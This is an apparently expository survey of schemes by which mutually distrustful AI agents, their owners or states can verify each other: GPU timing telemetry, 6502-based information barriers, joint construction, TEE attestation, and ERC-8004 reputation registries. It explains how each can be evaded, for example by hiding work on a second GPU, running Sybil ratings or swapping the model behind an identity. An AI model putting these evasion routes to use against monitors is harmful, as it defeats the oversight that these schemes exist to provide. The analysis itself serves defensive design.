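Memory-filling tests started on much smaller devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) timed methods for proving that a microcontroller has erased 2 to 8 KB of memory by filling it with new data. The fastest hash function was different on each device, so a verifier can't reuse one device's time limit on another.

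In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) scaled the idea up to 60 GB on Nvidia's H100 without trusted hardware. They aim to detect large undeclared AI workloads.

1. The verifier has the GPU store a 60 GB block of random data in its own fast memory.
2. At unpredictable times, it sends a new random number.
3. The GPU has to compute a hash that depends on this number and reads the block in an unpredictable order.
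4. The verifier checks the answer and how long it took.

When the block had moved to the computer's ordinary memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. The researchers also ran language models on the GPU during the test. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, didn't fit beside the block and pushed part of it into ordinary memory, which visibly delayed the answer.

Monfared and colleagues also tested puzzles that keep the processor busy, much as the LessWrong proposal suggests. The puzzles revealed other work on the GPU because it slowed the answers. But the time to solve a hash puzzle varies randomly, so the verifier needs many samples. Running puzzles continuously also uses power and slows the legitimate model. The memory test avoids most of this overhead because it runs only occasionally, although it permanently takes up 60 GB.

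The researchers give no rates of false alarms or missed cheating, and stress that their measurements aren't cryptographic proof of correct execution. They use tiny rounding differences to identify a GPU's model, but can't tell two GPUs of the same model apart. B's owner could therefore keep the block on a second H100 and use the first one freely. The memory test would also miss a hidden program small enough to fit beside the block, and a script that sends junk instead of computing credits doesn't need a GPU.

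## Verification between parties who distrust each other's hardware

Timing tests require A to know how B's processor behaves, and attestation requires A to trust the company that made it. If rival states own A and B, they may not agree on any chip, because each suspects the other of tampering with any hardware the other is willing to use.

Researchers in nuclear disarmament have worked on the same problem since about 1990. Suppose a treaty requires a country (the host) to dismantle some of its warheads. The host presents a container and declares that it holds a warhead. An inspector wants to check this, because the host could dismantle a fake and keep the real weapon. The inspector could measure the gamma rays that a warhead's plutonium or uranium gives off, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the weapon's design, which the host guards closely.

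The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures the object, analyses the result and displays only "pass" or "fail". The host must be confident that the device reveals nothing else. The inspector must be confident that the display depends on the measurement and that the host hasn't hidden a switch that makes everything pass. The inspector would also like to examine the device after the measurement, when it may still contain secret data. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, report that thirty years of research had not produced a device that satisfied both sides. Earlier prototypes relied on fairly complex hardware or software, and some ran Windows XP or Linux.

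### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser built their device around the MOS 6502, a processor designed in the 1970s and used in many early home computers. Their prototype is an Apple IIe with two add-on cards and a standard radiation detector.

They give two reasons why both sides could trust such an old chip. First, it has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a current processor, and runs at about 1 MHz, which leaves very little capacity for hidden functions. Second, a saboteur in the 1970s would have had to plan for an instrument nobody had designed yet, and the flaw would have had to go unnoticed for forty years.

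The 6502 also sold so widely that neither side has to get its chips from the other. Its current manufacturer estimates that total production may have reached ten billion. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. An inspector could run the same program on an original and on a copy and compare the results, much as Wheeler's test compares the output of two compilers.

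The measurement uses a template, a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors could choose that warhead at random from those carried by missiles or aircraft.

1. The detector turns each gamma ray into a voltage pulse, and the pulse's height depends on the ray's energy.
2. One of the cards converts the height into a number, and the 6502 counts how many rays fall into each of 256 energy channels.
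3. After 262,144 rays, which takes two to three minutes, the program merges the channels into 12 broad bins.
4. It compares the count in each bin, Mᵢ, with the template's count, Tᵢ, by calculating χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)²/Tᵢ. The object passes if the total is below an agreed threshold.

Suppose the template has 10,000 counts in one bin. Chance alone would typically shift a new measurement by about 100 counts, which adds 100²/10,000 = 1 to the total. A genuine object should therefore score around 12 over the 12 bins. A difference of 1,000 counts in a single bin adds 100, which was the provisional threshold in the tests.

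In those tests, a cobalt-60 source stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same source with some weak caesium-137 added stood in for the fake. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, and the scores were clearly distinct. This shows that a 6502 processor can tell the two apart, but the sources were small laboratory samples, so the tests don't show how the device would perform on real weapons.

The argument from age covers only the old parts. The two cards are new, and although their designs are public, each side still has to check that the cards match them. A chip labelled "6502" might also be a recent fake, especially since the 6502 is still in production. Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate using x-ray microscopy to compare a chip with the known design, as well as ways of confirming a chip's age directly.

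A 6502 is far too slow to run B's language model. It could run the short program that decides whether to release B's computing credits, although checking signatures would take a while. The instrument's own software is only about 4,000 bytes, so a person can read all of it.

### Opening nine devices out of ten

The inspector can't open a device that has measured a warhead, but can open others like it. In random selection, the host builds several devices to an agreed design. The inspector picks some at random to take apart and one of the rest to measure the warhead. The host built them all, so it doesn't have to worry that the inspector has bugged them, and the opened ones have never been near a warhead.

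If the host rigs one device out of ten and the inspector opens nine, the rigged one escapes only if it is the one left over, which has a probability of 1/10. The chance that it ends up in use is also 1/10 if the inspector opens fewer. Opening more devices helps because it stops the host from rigging several. With ten devices, a host that wants the best chance of getting a rigged one into use undetected faces these odds:

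| Devices opened | Best number to rig | A rigged device is used undetected | The inspector finds a rigged device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 5 | 28% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 90% |

Opening more than five devices makes the host more likely to be caught but doesn't reduce its chance of cheating successfully. To get that chance below 10%, the inspector has to ask for more devices.

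Whether a 10% chance of missing a rigged machine is low enough depends on what the host stands to gain and lose. Suppose B's owner supplies ten machines for the exchange with A and rigs one, and A opens nine. If A misses the rigged machine, B's owner gets 5 points. If A finds it, A defects and B's owner gets at most 1. Cheating is worth at most 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 points on average, compared with 3 for honesty. A state that could secretly keep a warhead, and expects only a diplomatic protest if the inspector catches it, might cheat even with a 10% chance of success.

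The odds assume a fair choice, which the two sides can arrange without trusting each other's random number generators. Each secretly picks a digit from 0 to 9, appends a long random string, and sends the other a hash of the result. Without the string, the other side could hash all ten digits and compare. After exchanging hashes, both reveal what they hashed and add the digits modulo 10. If the host picked 7 and the inspector 5, the inspector uses device number 2. The result is random as long as at least one side picked at random, and the hashes prevent either side from changing its digit after seeing the other's. A side that refuses to reveal its digit has to count as caught, because otherwise it could back out of draws it didn't like. Somebody also has to guard the chosen device so that the host can't swap it before the measurement.

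The odds also assume that the inspector will recognise a rigged device after opening it. If an inspection finds the flaw only one time in ten, the host can rig all ten devices and still have a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of passing nine inspections. This is a serious limitation for modern processors, where an inspector could miss a few altered transistors among billions. Random selection therefore works best with simple hardware like the 6502.

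### Building a new agent together

A and B could avoid inspecting each other's existing machines by building a new one. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) compares two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with not knowing what the other side knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the owners then have to keep watching the people who run the merged company. Two AIs that merged wouldn't need this continuing supervision, because they could check once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed goals.

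Dai later called the method secure joint construction. It extends a proposal by Tim Freeman in which one agent proves what code it runs by moving into a new machine that the other agent has helped to build. In Dai's version, both move:

1. A and B bargain until they agree on a decision procedure.
2. They build a machine that runs it, and each monitors the construction.
3. Each transfers its resources to the new machine and shuts down.

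The new machine's program can remove the risk of going first in the third step. If both agents transfer their resources, the machine carries out the exchange and each owner gets 3 points. If only A transfers its resources, the machine defects on A's behalf, so B's owner gets at most 1. Neither agent therefore has a reason to hold back.

Dai conjectured that merging allows the same agreements as reading each other's source code. Other participants in the discussion sketched a proof for two-player games. In both settings, an outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone, which is 1 point here.

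A commenter in the LessWrong thread on how AIs could see each other's source code objects that A now has to trust the new agent instead of B, which seems to recreate the original problem. The commenter adds that B could secretly build a second agent that defects, or fail to shut down.

Dai's original message already contains a reply: checking a new AI during its construction "seems much easier" than verifying what an existing one runs. This is plausible because B's owner may have had years to hide a second processor in B's machine, and A can't go back and check what was done in that time. In a joint build, both sides can start with an empty room and examine everything that comes in.

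Whether the old B has shut down matters less in a one-off exchange. Once the new machine controls the credits, the old B has nothing left to withhold. A therefore doesn't need to know what else B's owner is running, which audit logs and proofs of inference don't show. But A does need to confirm that the new machine has the credits and that B's owner hasn't kept a key that can take them back.

The parts are a bigger problem, because neither side saw the processors being made. The agents could buy a batch from a third country and select chips from it at random, if they can recognise a tampered chip. They could also extend the monitoring to the factory. But A and B are software, so they can watch any construction only through cameras and other instruments that their owners must supply and guard.

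### Negotiating programs in a neutral arena

Joint construction requires both agents to hand control of their resources to a successor. In a less drastic variant from another LessWrong discussion, each owner writes a small negotiating program and submits it to a neutral arena. The arena runs the programs together and outputs only the verdict, so neither side sees the other's program.

Inside the arena, each negotiating program receives the other's true source code, as the theory of program games assumes. Only these programs have to be easy to analyse, so B can remain a neural network that nobody understands, and even a human could take part. Each program's owner has a reason to make it easy to analyse, because a program like DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

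A critic of the idea points out that an owner could submit a sincere negotiator, collect whatever the other side concedes, and then ignore the verdict. The proposal's defender admits that it works only if both sides expect to respect the verdict. A and B could ensure this by depositing the credits and the dataset with the arena beforehand, so that the arena carries out its own verdict. This makes the arena an escrow service, and both owners have to trust its hardware and its operator. If they can't find a suitable operator, they could build the arena together, but that brings back the problem of the parts.

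Dai noticed a related difficulty in 2008. AIs that can't merge might instead modify themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party to verify the change. But as more of them join together, fewer outsiders are left to do the verifying, and when only two groups remain, there is no third party.

### Linking Intel machines to AMD machines

Another approach lets each side keep its preferred manufacturer. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, a design for AI systems spread over several clouds. It ties each agent's identity to its trusted execution environment and records the attestations on a blockchain. Its protocol lets a program in Intel's TDX and one in AMD's SEV-SNP attest to each other "without requiring shared trust infrastructure".

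Posting attestation quotes on a blockchain removes the need for a common service that both sides trust, but each side still has to trust the other's manufacturer. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) traces TDX attestations back to Intel's manufacturing infrastructure and SEV-SNP attestations to AMD's root certificate. The blockchain shows that somebody posted a particular quote at a certain time, but it would preserve a quote forged with a stolen key just as reliably.

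If A and B each suspect one of the two manufacturers, they would do better to run the program that releases the credits on both kinds of hardware and require both copies to approve. A cheat would then have to corrupt both manufacturers. As with several site operators, this weakens confidentiality, since either manufacturer could leak a secret that both copies hold.

There is also a puzzle about how two programs can recognise each other. If A's program contains the measurement of B's, and B's contains the measurement of A's, neither measurement can come first. Writing B's measurement into A's program changes the measurement of A's program, so somebody has to update B's, which changes B's measurement again. *Cerisier* (2026) formally verifies a model of a solution called MAGE, by Chen and Zhang, which treats the code separately from a table of identities:

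1. Hash each program without the table. Call the results a and b.
2. Add the same table, containing a and b, to the end of both programs.
3. To find B's full measurement, A's program takes b and continues the hash over the table. B's program does the same with a.

Because a and b are fixed before the table exists, adding the table doesn't change them. Two programs from different developers can therefore check each other without a third party to hold the list, but they still rely on the hardware to measure them correctly.

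### Agreements between states about AI

States might want to verify each other's AI systems for much the same reasons that they verify warheads. A treaty could forbid the military use of civilian data centres or the building of a superintelligence. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that states can verify such agreements without either side revealing its secrets. One advantage of using a program instead of human inspectors, who remember what they see, is that both sides can examine the program beforehand to make sure that it stores and transmits only what the test requires.

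Some of this already works between organisations that are on good terms. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the participants inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. The method is one of a family that uses TEEs and similar hardware.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) also uses TEEs, for safety audits in which the developer and the auditor both have information they want to keep secret. Each participant checks the attestation directly, so nobody has to take another participant's word or rely on a central verification service. The signatures still trace back to the chip's manufacturer. The paper also states that the machine's owner can't forge the attestation. That claim is too strong, because in the attacks of 2025 an owner with physical access to the memory forged one.

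Harack considers TEEs good enough to start with for commercial models, but not for state secrets, because their designers didn't have an attack by a great power in mind. For states, he proposes a combination of cryptographic commitments and a neutral data centre, taken from a 2025 report that he co-wrote:

1. The state under inspection runs its AI work on its own hardware, which produces commitments to the data and computations as it goes.
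2. Later, it brings the data to a highly secure data centre that both states oversee. The commitments show whether these are the original data.
3. The other state's tests run on the data there, and the inspecting state learns only the results.

The tests may have to stay secret too. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a state that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

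This plan relies on hardware in two places. The first is the hardware that produces the commitments. If the inspected state can tamper with it, that state can commit to a harmless substitute and pass every later test. In 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed wiretaps that are meant to avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. The states would only need to agree on the taps, which are far simpler than AI chips. But inspectors would have to find every wire and make sure that nobody reroutes one later.

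The second place is the neutral data centre. Its computers have to run large models, which a 6502 can't do, so both states would have to accept modern chips that neither can fully inspect. A faulty chip might leak the inspected state's secrets or falsify the results. Joint guards could keep either state from tampering with the machines after delivery, and choosing machines at random from a large batch would make it harder to plant a few rigged ones. Neither measure would reveal a flaw that the manufacturer had put into every chip. Harack expects a robust version of the whole system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

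Even with perfect hardware in both places, the commitments cover only the computers that a state has declared. To check for undeclared computers, its rival would need other evidence, such as records of chip sales, satellite images or intelligence reports.

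## Reputation among AI agents: the ERC-8004 registries

If A can't inspect B's program or its machine, it can still look at how B has treated others. When cheating would lose B enough future business, A can rely on B without knowing what B runs or who guards its hardware. People often deal with unfamiliar shops on this basis, and since January 2026 a set of public registries has offered AI agents something similar.

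### How future exchanges keep B honest

Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly without ever knowing which round will be the last. The discount factor, δ, is what a point in the next round is worth to B now. It is below 1 if B's owner is impatient or if there may not be a next round. With δ = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81.

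A cooperates until B defects, and from then on always defects. B's total is then worth:

- R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ) if B always cooperates
- T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ) if B defects now and both defect in every later round

Cooperating is at least as good for B as defecting when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the payoffs used here, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, B gains 2 points now by defecting but loses 2 points in every later round, a loss worth 18 points today.

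A and B meet only once, so A can't punish B for cheating, but B's later partners can if they know what B did. The same condition on δ applies if the record of B's behaviour is accurate and every future partner acts on it. B's loss from being punished is also limited. In an exchange ten times as large as usual, B would gain 20 points by cheating but lose only 18. B's owner could therefore build up a good record in small exchanges and cheat in a large one.

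### Rejoining under a new name

The calculation also assumes that B can't escape its record. Suppose B can cheat and rejoin under a new name in the next round for a fee F, and other agents cooperate with newcomers. B then gains an extra T − R = 2 points by cheating and pays F one round later. The fee deters this only if δF is at least 2, so at δ = 0.9, F must be at least about 2.22 points. If new names are free, B can cheat a new partner every round and get 5 points each time, so other agents have no reason to cooperate with an unfamiliar name.

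In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found that a community with free names can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues". For example, an established agent may defect against a newcomer, who has to cooperate anyway to earn a good record. The newcomer gets 0 points in that exchange instead of 3. An agent that cheats and returns under a new name loses these 3 points, which is more than the 2.22 needed to deter cheating. But honest newcomers lose them too, and the two agents together earn 5 points instead of 6.

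Friedman and Resnick prove that no convention can achieve much more cooperation than this in a large population where players come and go, can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes. A real entry fee would let everyone trust newcomers, but it would keep out those who expect to earn little. They also suggest giving each participant a single free name that nobody can replace. Cryptography can stop the authority that issues the names from learning who uses which one, but the authority still has to recognise anyone who asks for a second name. With AI agents, it would have to recognise their owners, since one owner can start a thousand agents.

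### Three registries on a blockchain

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. It can also store smart contracts, which are programs that all these computers run in the same way. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard set of smart contracts for Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The contracts are meant to let agents from different organisations find and assess each other "without pre‑existing trust", for tasks ranging from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis.

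The standard has three parts:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token. The token's holder is the agent's owner. It points to a file that describes the agent and how to contact it.
- The reputation registry stores scores that clients give to agents, with labels such as "uptime" to show what the score measures.
- The validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work, for example an attestation, a cryptographic proof or the result of running the job again.

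The first two registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. In April 2026, *Contract addresses + ABIs*, documentation from the blockchain access provider Quicknode, listed the validation registry as running only on test networks. Agents that consulted the registries in those months therefore had to rely on scores from clients.

The rules about who may rate an agent changed over time. In the first draft, an agent had to authorise each client who rated it. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this requirement and limited scores to the range from 0 to 100. It also warned that authorisation only partly prevents spam, because one party can still run many fake clients. The contracts that went live require no authorisation and accept almost any number as a score, from anyone except the agent's owner and operators. A dishonest agent can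 no longer block a bad review by refusing to authorise the client, but people can now rate agents they have never dealt with.

### What the registries contained in May 2026

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They also looked for Sybil identities, meaning many identities secretly run by one party:

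| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
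| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents don't appear to be working agents. On Ethereum, 53% have no description file. Over 49,000 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, share one description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". The percentages in the second row are upper limits, because they count agents that declare a service, whether or not the service responds.

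The scores aren't comparable either. Some reviewers use a scale from 0 to 5, others use 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, scores labelled "review" mix the first two scales. The registry's summary function takes a plain average, so one extreme number can outweigh any amount of honest feedback. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that one score of about −155,000 would bring that average to 0.

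Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would stop that attack, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average more slowly by adding perfect scores. For labels that appear to use this scale, the typical agent needs one more score of 100 to lift its average to 90. Raising the average of n existing ratings from m to a target τ takes about n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect scores. An agent with 20 ratings that average 80 needs 20 × 10/10 = 20 perfect scores to reach 90, which would cost about five cents on Base.

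Xiong and colleagues compare this cost with the money at stake. Among agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents, 259 times the cost of a rating. That comparison somewhat overstates what an attacker could gain, since a cheat can't steal what earlier clients paid. The entry fee is a better comparison. If a point is worth $10, a fee has to be about $22 to deter cheating, which is enough to buy roughly 8,000 ratings on Base.

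Reviewers don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent they rate. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain come with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the kind agents commonly use. The few ratings on Base that claim a payment are no more reliable, because the registry doesn't check the claim and 92.6% of these ratings come from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring a verified payment. This would stop people from rating agents they never paid, but an owner could still pay its own agent from a second account, get the money back and lose only the transaction fees.

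### Flagging reviewers by who funded them

A new account on these blockchains normally needs coins to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up which account first sent coins to each reviewer, which account first funded that one, and so on. They flagged several reviewers as a coordinated group if their trails led back to the same account.

This method can flag innocent people. Many users get their first coins from an exchange, a company that sends withdrawals to thousands of customers from a few accounts. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they don't describe any filter for exchanges' ordinary accounts. Two strangers who use the same exchange could therefore look like one party. The method can also miss a careful cheat who funds each fake reviewer from a different source.

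Some reviewers' behaviour is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total there. Nearly three quarters of their scores were exactly 70.

Some of the flagged accounts may belong to automated testing services rather than cheats. A score of 70 is odd for someone trying to promote an agent. The effect of the flagged ratings also differed by chain: among agents that had other ratings left, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The percentages are best read as rough estimates of how many reviewers share a controller. A shouldn't count 20 accounts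 with one controller as 20 independent opinions, even if the controller is honest.

Newer figures look similar. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026 and found that about 95% of agents had no clients on record. Only 35 agents had more than four clients, and agents rarely rated each other. A commenter on the study points out that agents may work together without recording anything on the blockchain, so the registry could miss real activity.

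By early December 2026 the registries had grown to about 2.4 million registrations and 911,582 ratings, according to ASPERN's *rating changes*, a live page from a company that sells data about AI agents. ASPERN covers more blockchains than the May figures did, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Ten accounts had written 34% of the ratings, and 92% of rated agents had exactly one rater. Replacing the average with a median, as Xiong and colleagues suggest, doesn't change the result for an agent with only one score.

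### Why counting identities fails

John Douceur named this kind of attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He asked how a computer on an open network could tell whether two names belong to different parties without a central authority to vouch for them.

One way is to require a task for every name that uses up some resource, such as computing power. If the weakest honest participant can do one unit of work in the time allowed, a party that can do 100 units can pass as 100 participants. The tasks for all the names also have to run at the same time. Otherwise, one machine can do them one after another for any number of names. The other way is to accept a name if enough participants with accepted names vouch for it, but a party that already controls that many accepted names can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are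 always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman showed in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that a large class of formulas for combining the ratings can't help with this problem. They treat the ratings as a network, with an arrow from each rater to each agent it rated and a number on each arrow. A reputation function calculates a score for every agent from this network. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows and numbers, and not on who the agents are. Plain averages are symmetric, and so is the original version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages.

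The theorem is that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, unless it always ranks everyone equally. Sybil-proof here means that an agent can't catch up with a higher-ranked one by creating more identities. The proof is short:

1. Take any network in which some agent W ranks above B.
2. B creates a new identity for every agent in the network, and has these identities rate each other exactly as the originals do.
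3. The network now consists of two identical halves with no arrows between them. Swapping the halves changes only the names, so a symmetric function has to give W and its copy the same score.
4. B controls the copy of W. It now has an identity that ranks as high as W, although B used to rank lower.

On a blockchain, B's owner can read the entire network and copy it. At the median cost per rating, copying all 122,798 ratings on Base would come to about $330, plus the cost of registering the new identities. The dates would show which half is the copy, but a rule that favours older identities puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage again, and a cheat can get around it by registering identities years in advance.

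### Scores that start from A

Cheng and Friedman also found functions that do resist Sybil identities. These calculate every score relative to a chosen starting agent, which can be A itself.

Suppose A trusts agent C up to 4 points and agent D up to 2, based on its own experience. C trusts B up to 3 points, and D trusts B up to 1. A can treat these numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculate how much could flow from A to B. At most 3 points can flow through C and 1 through D, so B's score is 4.

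B now creates a thousand identities that trust each other up to a million points. Anything that flows from A to these identities must first pass through the pipes from C and D to B, which carry at most 3 + 1 = 4 points. B can't widen those pipes, because only C and D decide how much they trust B. So none of the identities can score more than 4.

This function stops B from raising its own score, but B may still lower a rival's. If some of A's trust in W flows through B, B can split into two identities, one that receives trust and one that passes it on, with no pipe between them. W then loses that part of its score and may fall below B. Cheng and Friedman show that counting only the single best path also prevents this. A path's score is the width of its narrowest pipe, so B would score 3, through C. If W's best path runs through B, W can't score higher than B, so B gains nothing by cutting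 the path.

Both functions also give a cheat that rejoins under a new name a score of 0 until someone A trusts, directly or indirectly, starts to trust it. Honest newcomers start at 0 too, as expected from Friedman and Resnick's result.

A reputation system that anyone can join for almost no money therefore needs a root too, and the root can be A's own past dealings. ERC-8004 allows for this because, in the version that went live, anyone requesting a summary of an agent's ratings must list the reviewers to include. In the standard's early drafts, other services were meant to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet.

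If A is new, it has no past dealings, so every score it calculates is 0. It then has to get a starting point from someone else, such as its owner's list of known businesses or the reviewers a marketplace recommends. The functions also can't detect undeserved trust along a path. B may cheat A even after a dozen honest dealings with C.

### A stable name with a different agent behind it

An AI agent's good reputation can deter cheating, because whoever owns the agent's name would lose future income if that reputation were damaged. It can also serve as evidence, because a program that behaved well before will probably do so again. But the name may pass to a new owner, which removes the deterrent, and the program behind the name may change, which makes the record poor evidence.

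An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and its ratings go with it. Someone planning one large fraud can therefore buy a trusted identity instead of building one over months. A transfer alone isn't suspicious, because some platforms register identities in bulk and then hand them out. Xiong and colleagues found that an account linked to one such platform, Nookplot, had transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities. A could ignore ratings from before the last transfer, but selling the account that holds the token, or the company that controls the account, leaves no transfer on record.

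The program is even easier to change. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an agent's registered identity doesn't include its language model, although agents can behave very differently with different models. An owner can replace the model, rewrite the prompt or add a tool in a few seconds without changing the agent's name or ratings. The change may be honest, and someone other than the owner may make it. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that an agent may depend on a model, data providers and other agents that third parties control.

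Businesses also change while keeping their names, but replacing the whole staff overnight would be difficult and conspicuous. Designers of identity systems often want names to outlast changes. For example, a separate draft Ethereum standard lists "Stable identifiers that survive key rotation" among its reasons for using human-readable names.

A developer who posts as maceip argues in the *ERC-8004* thread that a record should link the person who authorised an action, the agent's identity, a measurement of the code that acted, and the limits of the authorisation. The measurement would have to come from an attestation or something similar. Another participant agrees that the existing proposals don't cover it.

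With such measurements, A could set aside the ratings that an earlier version of B had earned. But if every update wiped the record, an honest owner who fixed a small mistake in the prompt would have to rebuild B's reputation from scratch. If the record survived updates, a cheat could keep its old ratings by calling a new program an update. A has to judge how much of the old record still applies, and a new hash doesn't show how big the change was.

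Measurements would also have an advantage over human reputation. If B is one of 10,000 agents that run the same program with the same prompt, A can learn about B from all their records. A would learn little from those records about B's owner, who could still feed the program misleading inputs.

### Deposits that a cheat can lose

A stake is a deposit that a smart contract holds and, if the depositor breaks the rules, destroys or pays to somebody else, which blockchain developers call slashing. A deposit of just over 2 points deters B only if B is certain to lose it after cheating. If only half of all cheats lose their deposits, the deposit has to be more than 4 points. One deposit also can't cover many exchanges at once. If B starts 100 exchanges on the same day and cheats in all of them, it gains 200 points and loses only one deposit.

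Deposits do less to discourage fake reviewers. If every reviewer had to deposit $22, a thousand fake reviewers would tie up $22,000, but their owner would get the money back unless somebody proved they were fake. At 5% annual interest, locking up each deposit for a week costs about two cents. A nonrefundable fee would be more effective, but honest reviewers would have to pay it too, for feedback that mostly benefits others.

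Someone also has to decide when a deposit is forfeited. For pure computation, this can be nearly automatic. In the *ERC-8004* thread, the developers of a system called AgentChain describe how it settles disputes:

1. The client deposits the payment, and the agent doing the work locks up collateral and submits its result.
2. During a waiting period, anyone who thinks that the result is wrong can challenge it.
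3. The two sides repeatedly divide the computation into eight parts and pick out the part where they disagree. For four billion steps, 11 rounds are enough to isolate a single step.
4. A proof of that one step shows who is right, and the loser forfeits its deposit.

This works only if the job is a computation that others can repeat exactly and at least one honest party checks it in time. Judging whether A's dataset is real or junk isn't such a computation. Another proposal in the *ERC-8004* thread would let agents report bad behaviour if they put up a small bond, to discourage frivolous reports. Somebody would still have to decide whether a contested report is true.

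*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a system that combines an agent's records from several blockchains and lets whoever holds a "slasher" role decide whether to penalize the agent. Penalties would lower the agent's score and stay on record even if it later unlinked the account where it misbehaved. A would have to trust the holder of that role, and a cheat could still start again under an unconnected name. The system would also give full weight only to scores based on at least 1,024 ratings. At the median cost per rating on Base, that many fake ratings would cost less than $3 in total.

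A participant in the ERC-8004 thread who runs a service that judges agents' planned actions argues that slashing doesn't suit such services, because nobody can objectively prove an individual judgement wrong. On this view, A should look at how the judge's past verdicts turned out. But then A needs a reputation system for judges, and a judge with a poor record can start again under a new name.

### What a deposit assumes about the ledger

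Even if everyone agrees that B cheated, A depends on the ledger to carry out the penalty. The smart contract that holds the deposit must have no exploitable bugs, and nobody on B's side can have a key that can change it. The ledger must also accept A's complaint before the waiting period ends and B can withdraw the money. If the people who decide which transactions go into the ledger delay the complaint past that point, B keeps its deposit. On Base, Coinbase alone has run the computer that orders transactions, although users can also submit them through Ethereum.

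The penalty also has to be permanent. Ethereum prevents Sybil attacks on the ledger by giving the computers that approve new entries votes in proportion to the coins they have staked. To make the ledger finalise two conflicting histories, an attacker would need at least a third of all staked coins and would stand to lose them. This is the resource test that Douceur considered, with money in place of computing power. It assumes that no one party controls a third or more of the staked coins under many separate names, and the ledger can't check that assumption.

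Finally, the deposit has to keep its value. A deposit held in a volatile coin could fall from 3 points today to less than 2 by the time B decides whether to cheat. Several of the proposed schemes use USDC, a coin that a company issues and promises to exchange for a dollar. This avoids most of the price risk, but A then relies on the issuer to keep its promise and not to freeze the account that holds the deposit.

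## What each scheme assumes, and whether one can replace another

Even if B puts down a deposit that it would lose by cheating, A still relies on a ledger, a judge and the issuer of a coin. The table compares these assumptions with those of the other schemes. Its last column shows whether A would notice that somebody had broken the scheme before sending its dataset.

| Scheme | Question it answers | What A takes on trust | Who can break it | Would A notice in time? |
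|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-based handshake | Behaviour | B runs the source it showed; the proof system is sound; the checker has no bugs | B's owner; anyone who finds a bug in the checker | Only if a second checker disagrees |
| Hardware attestation | Identity and execution, at start-up | Signing keys, the chip, reference values, custody | The manufacturer, the site operator, anyone with time alone with the machine | No |
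| Proof of inference | Which model produced an output | A hash function, the constraints, the checking software, sometimes a set-up string | Anyone who finds a flaw or kept the set-up secret | No |
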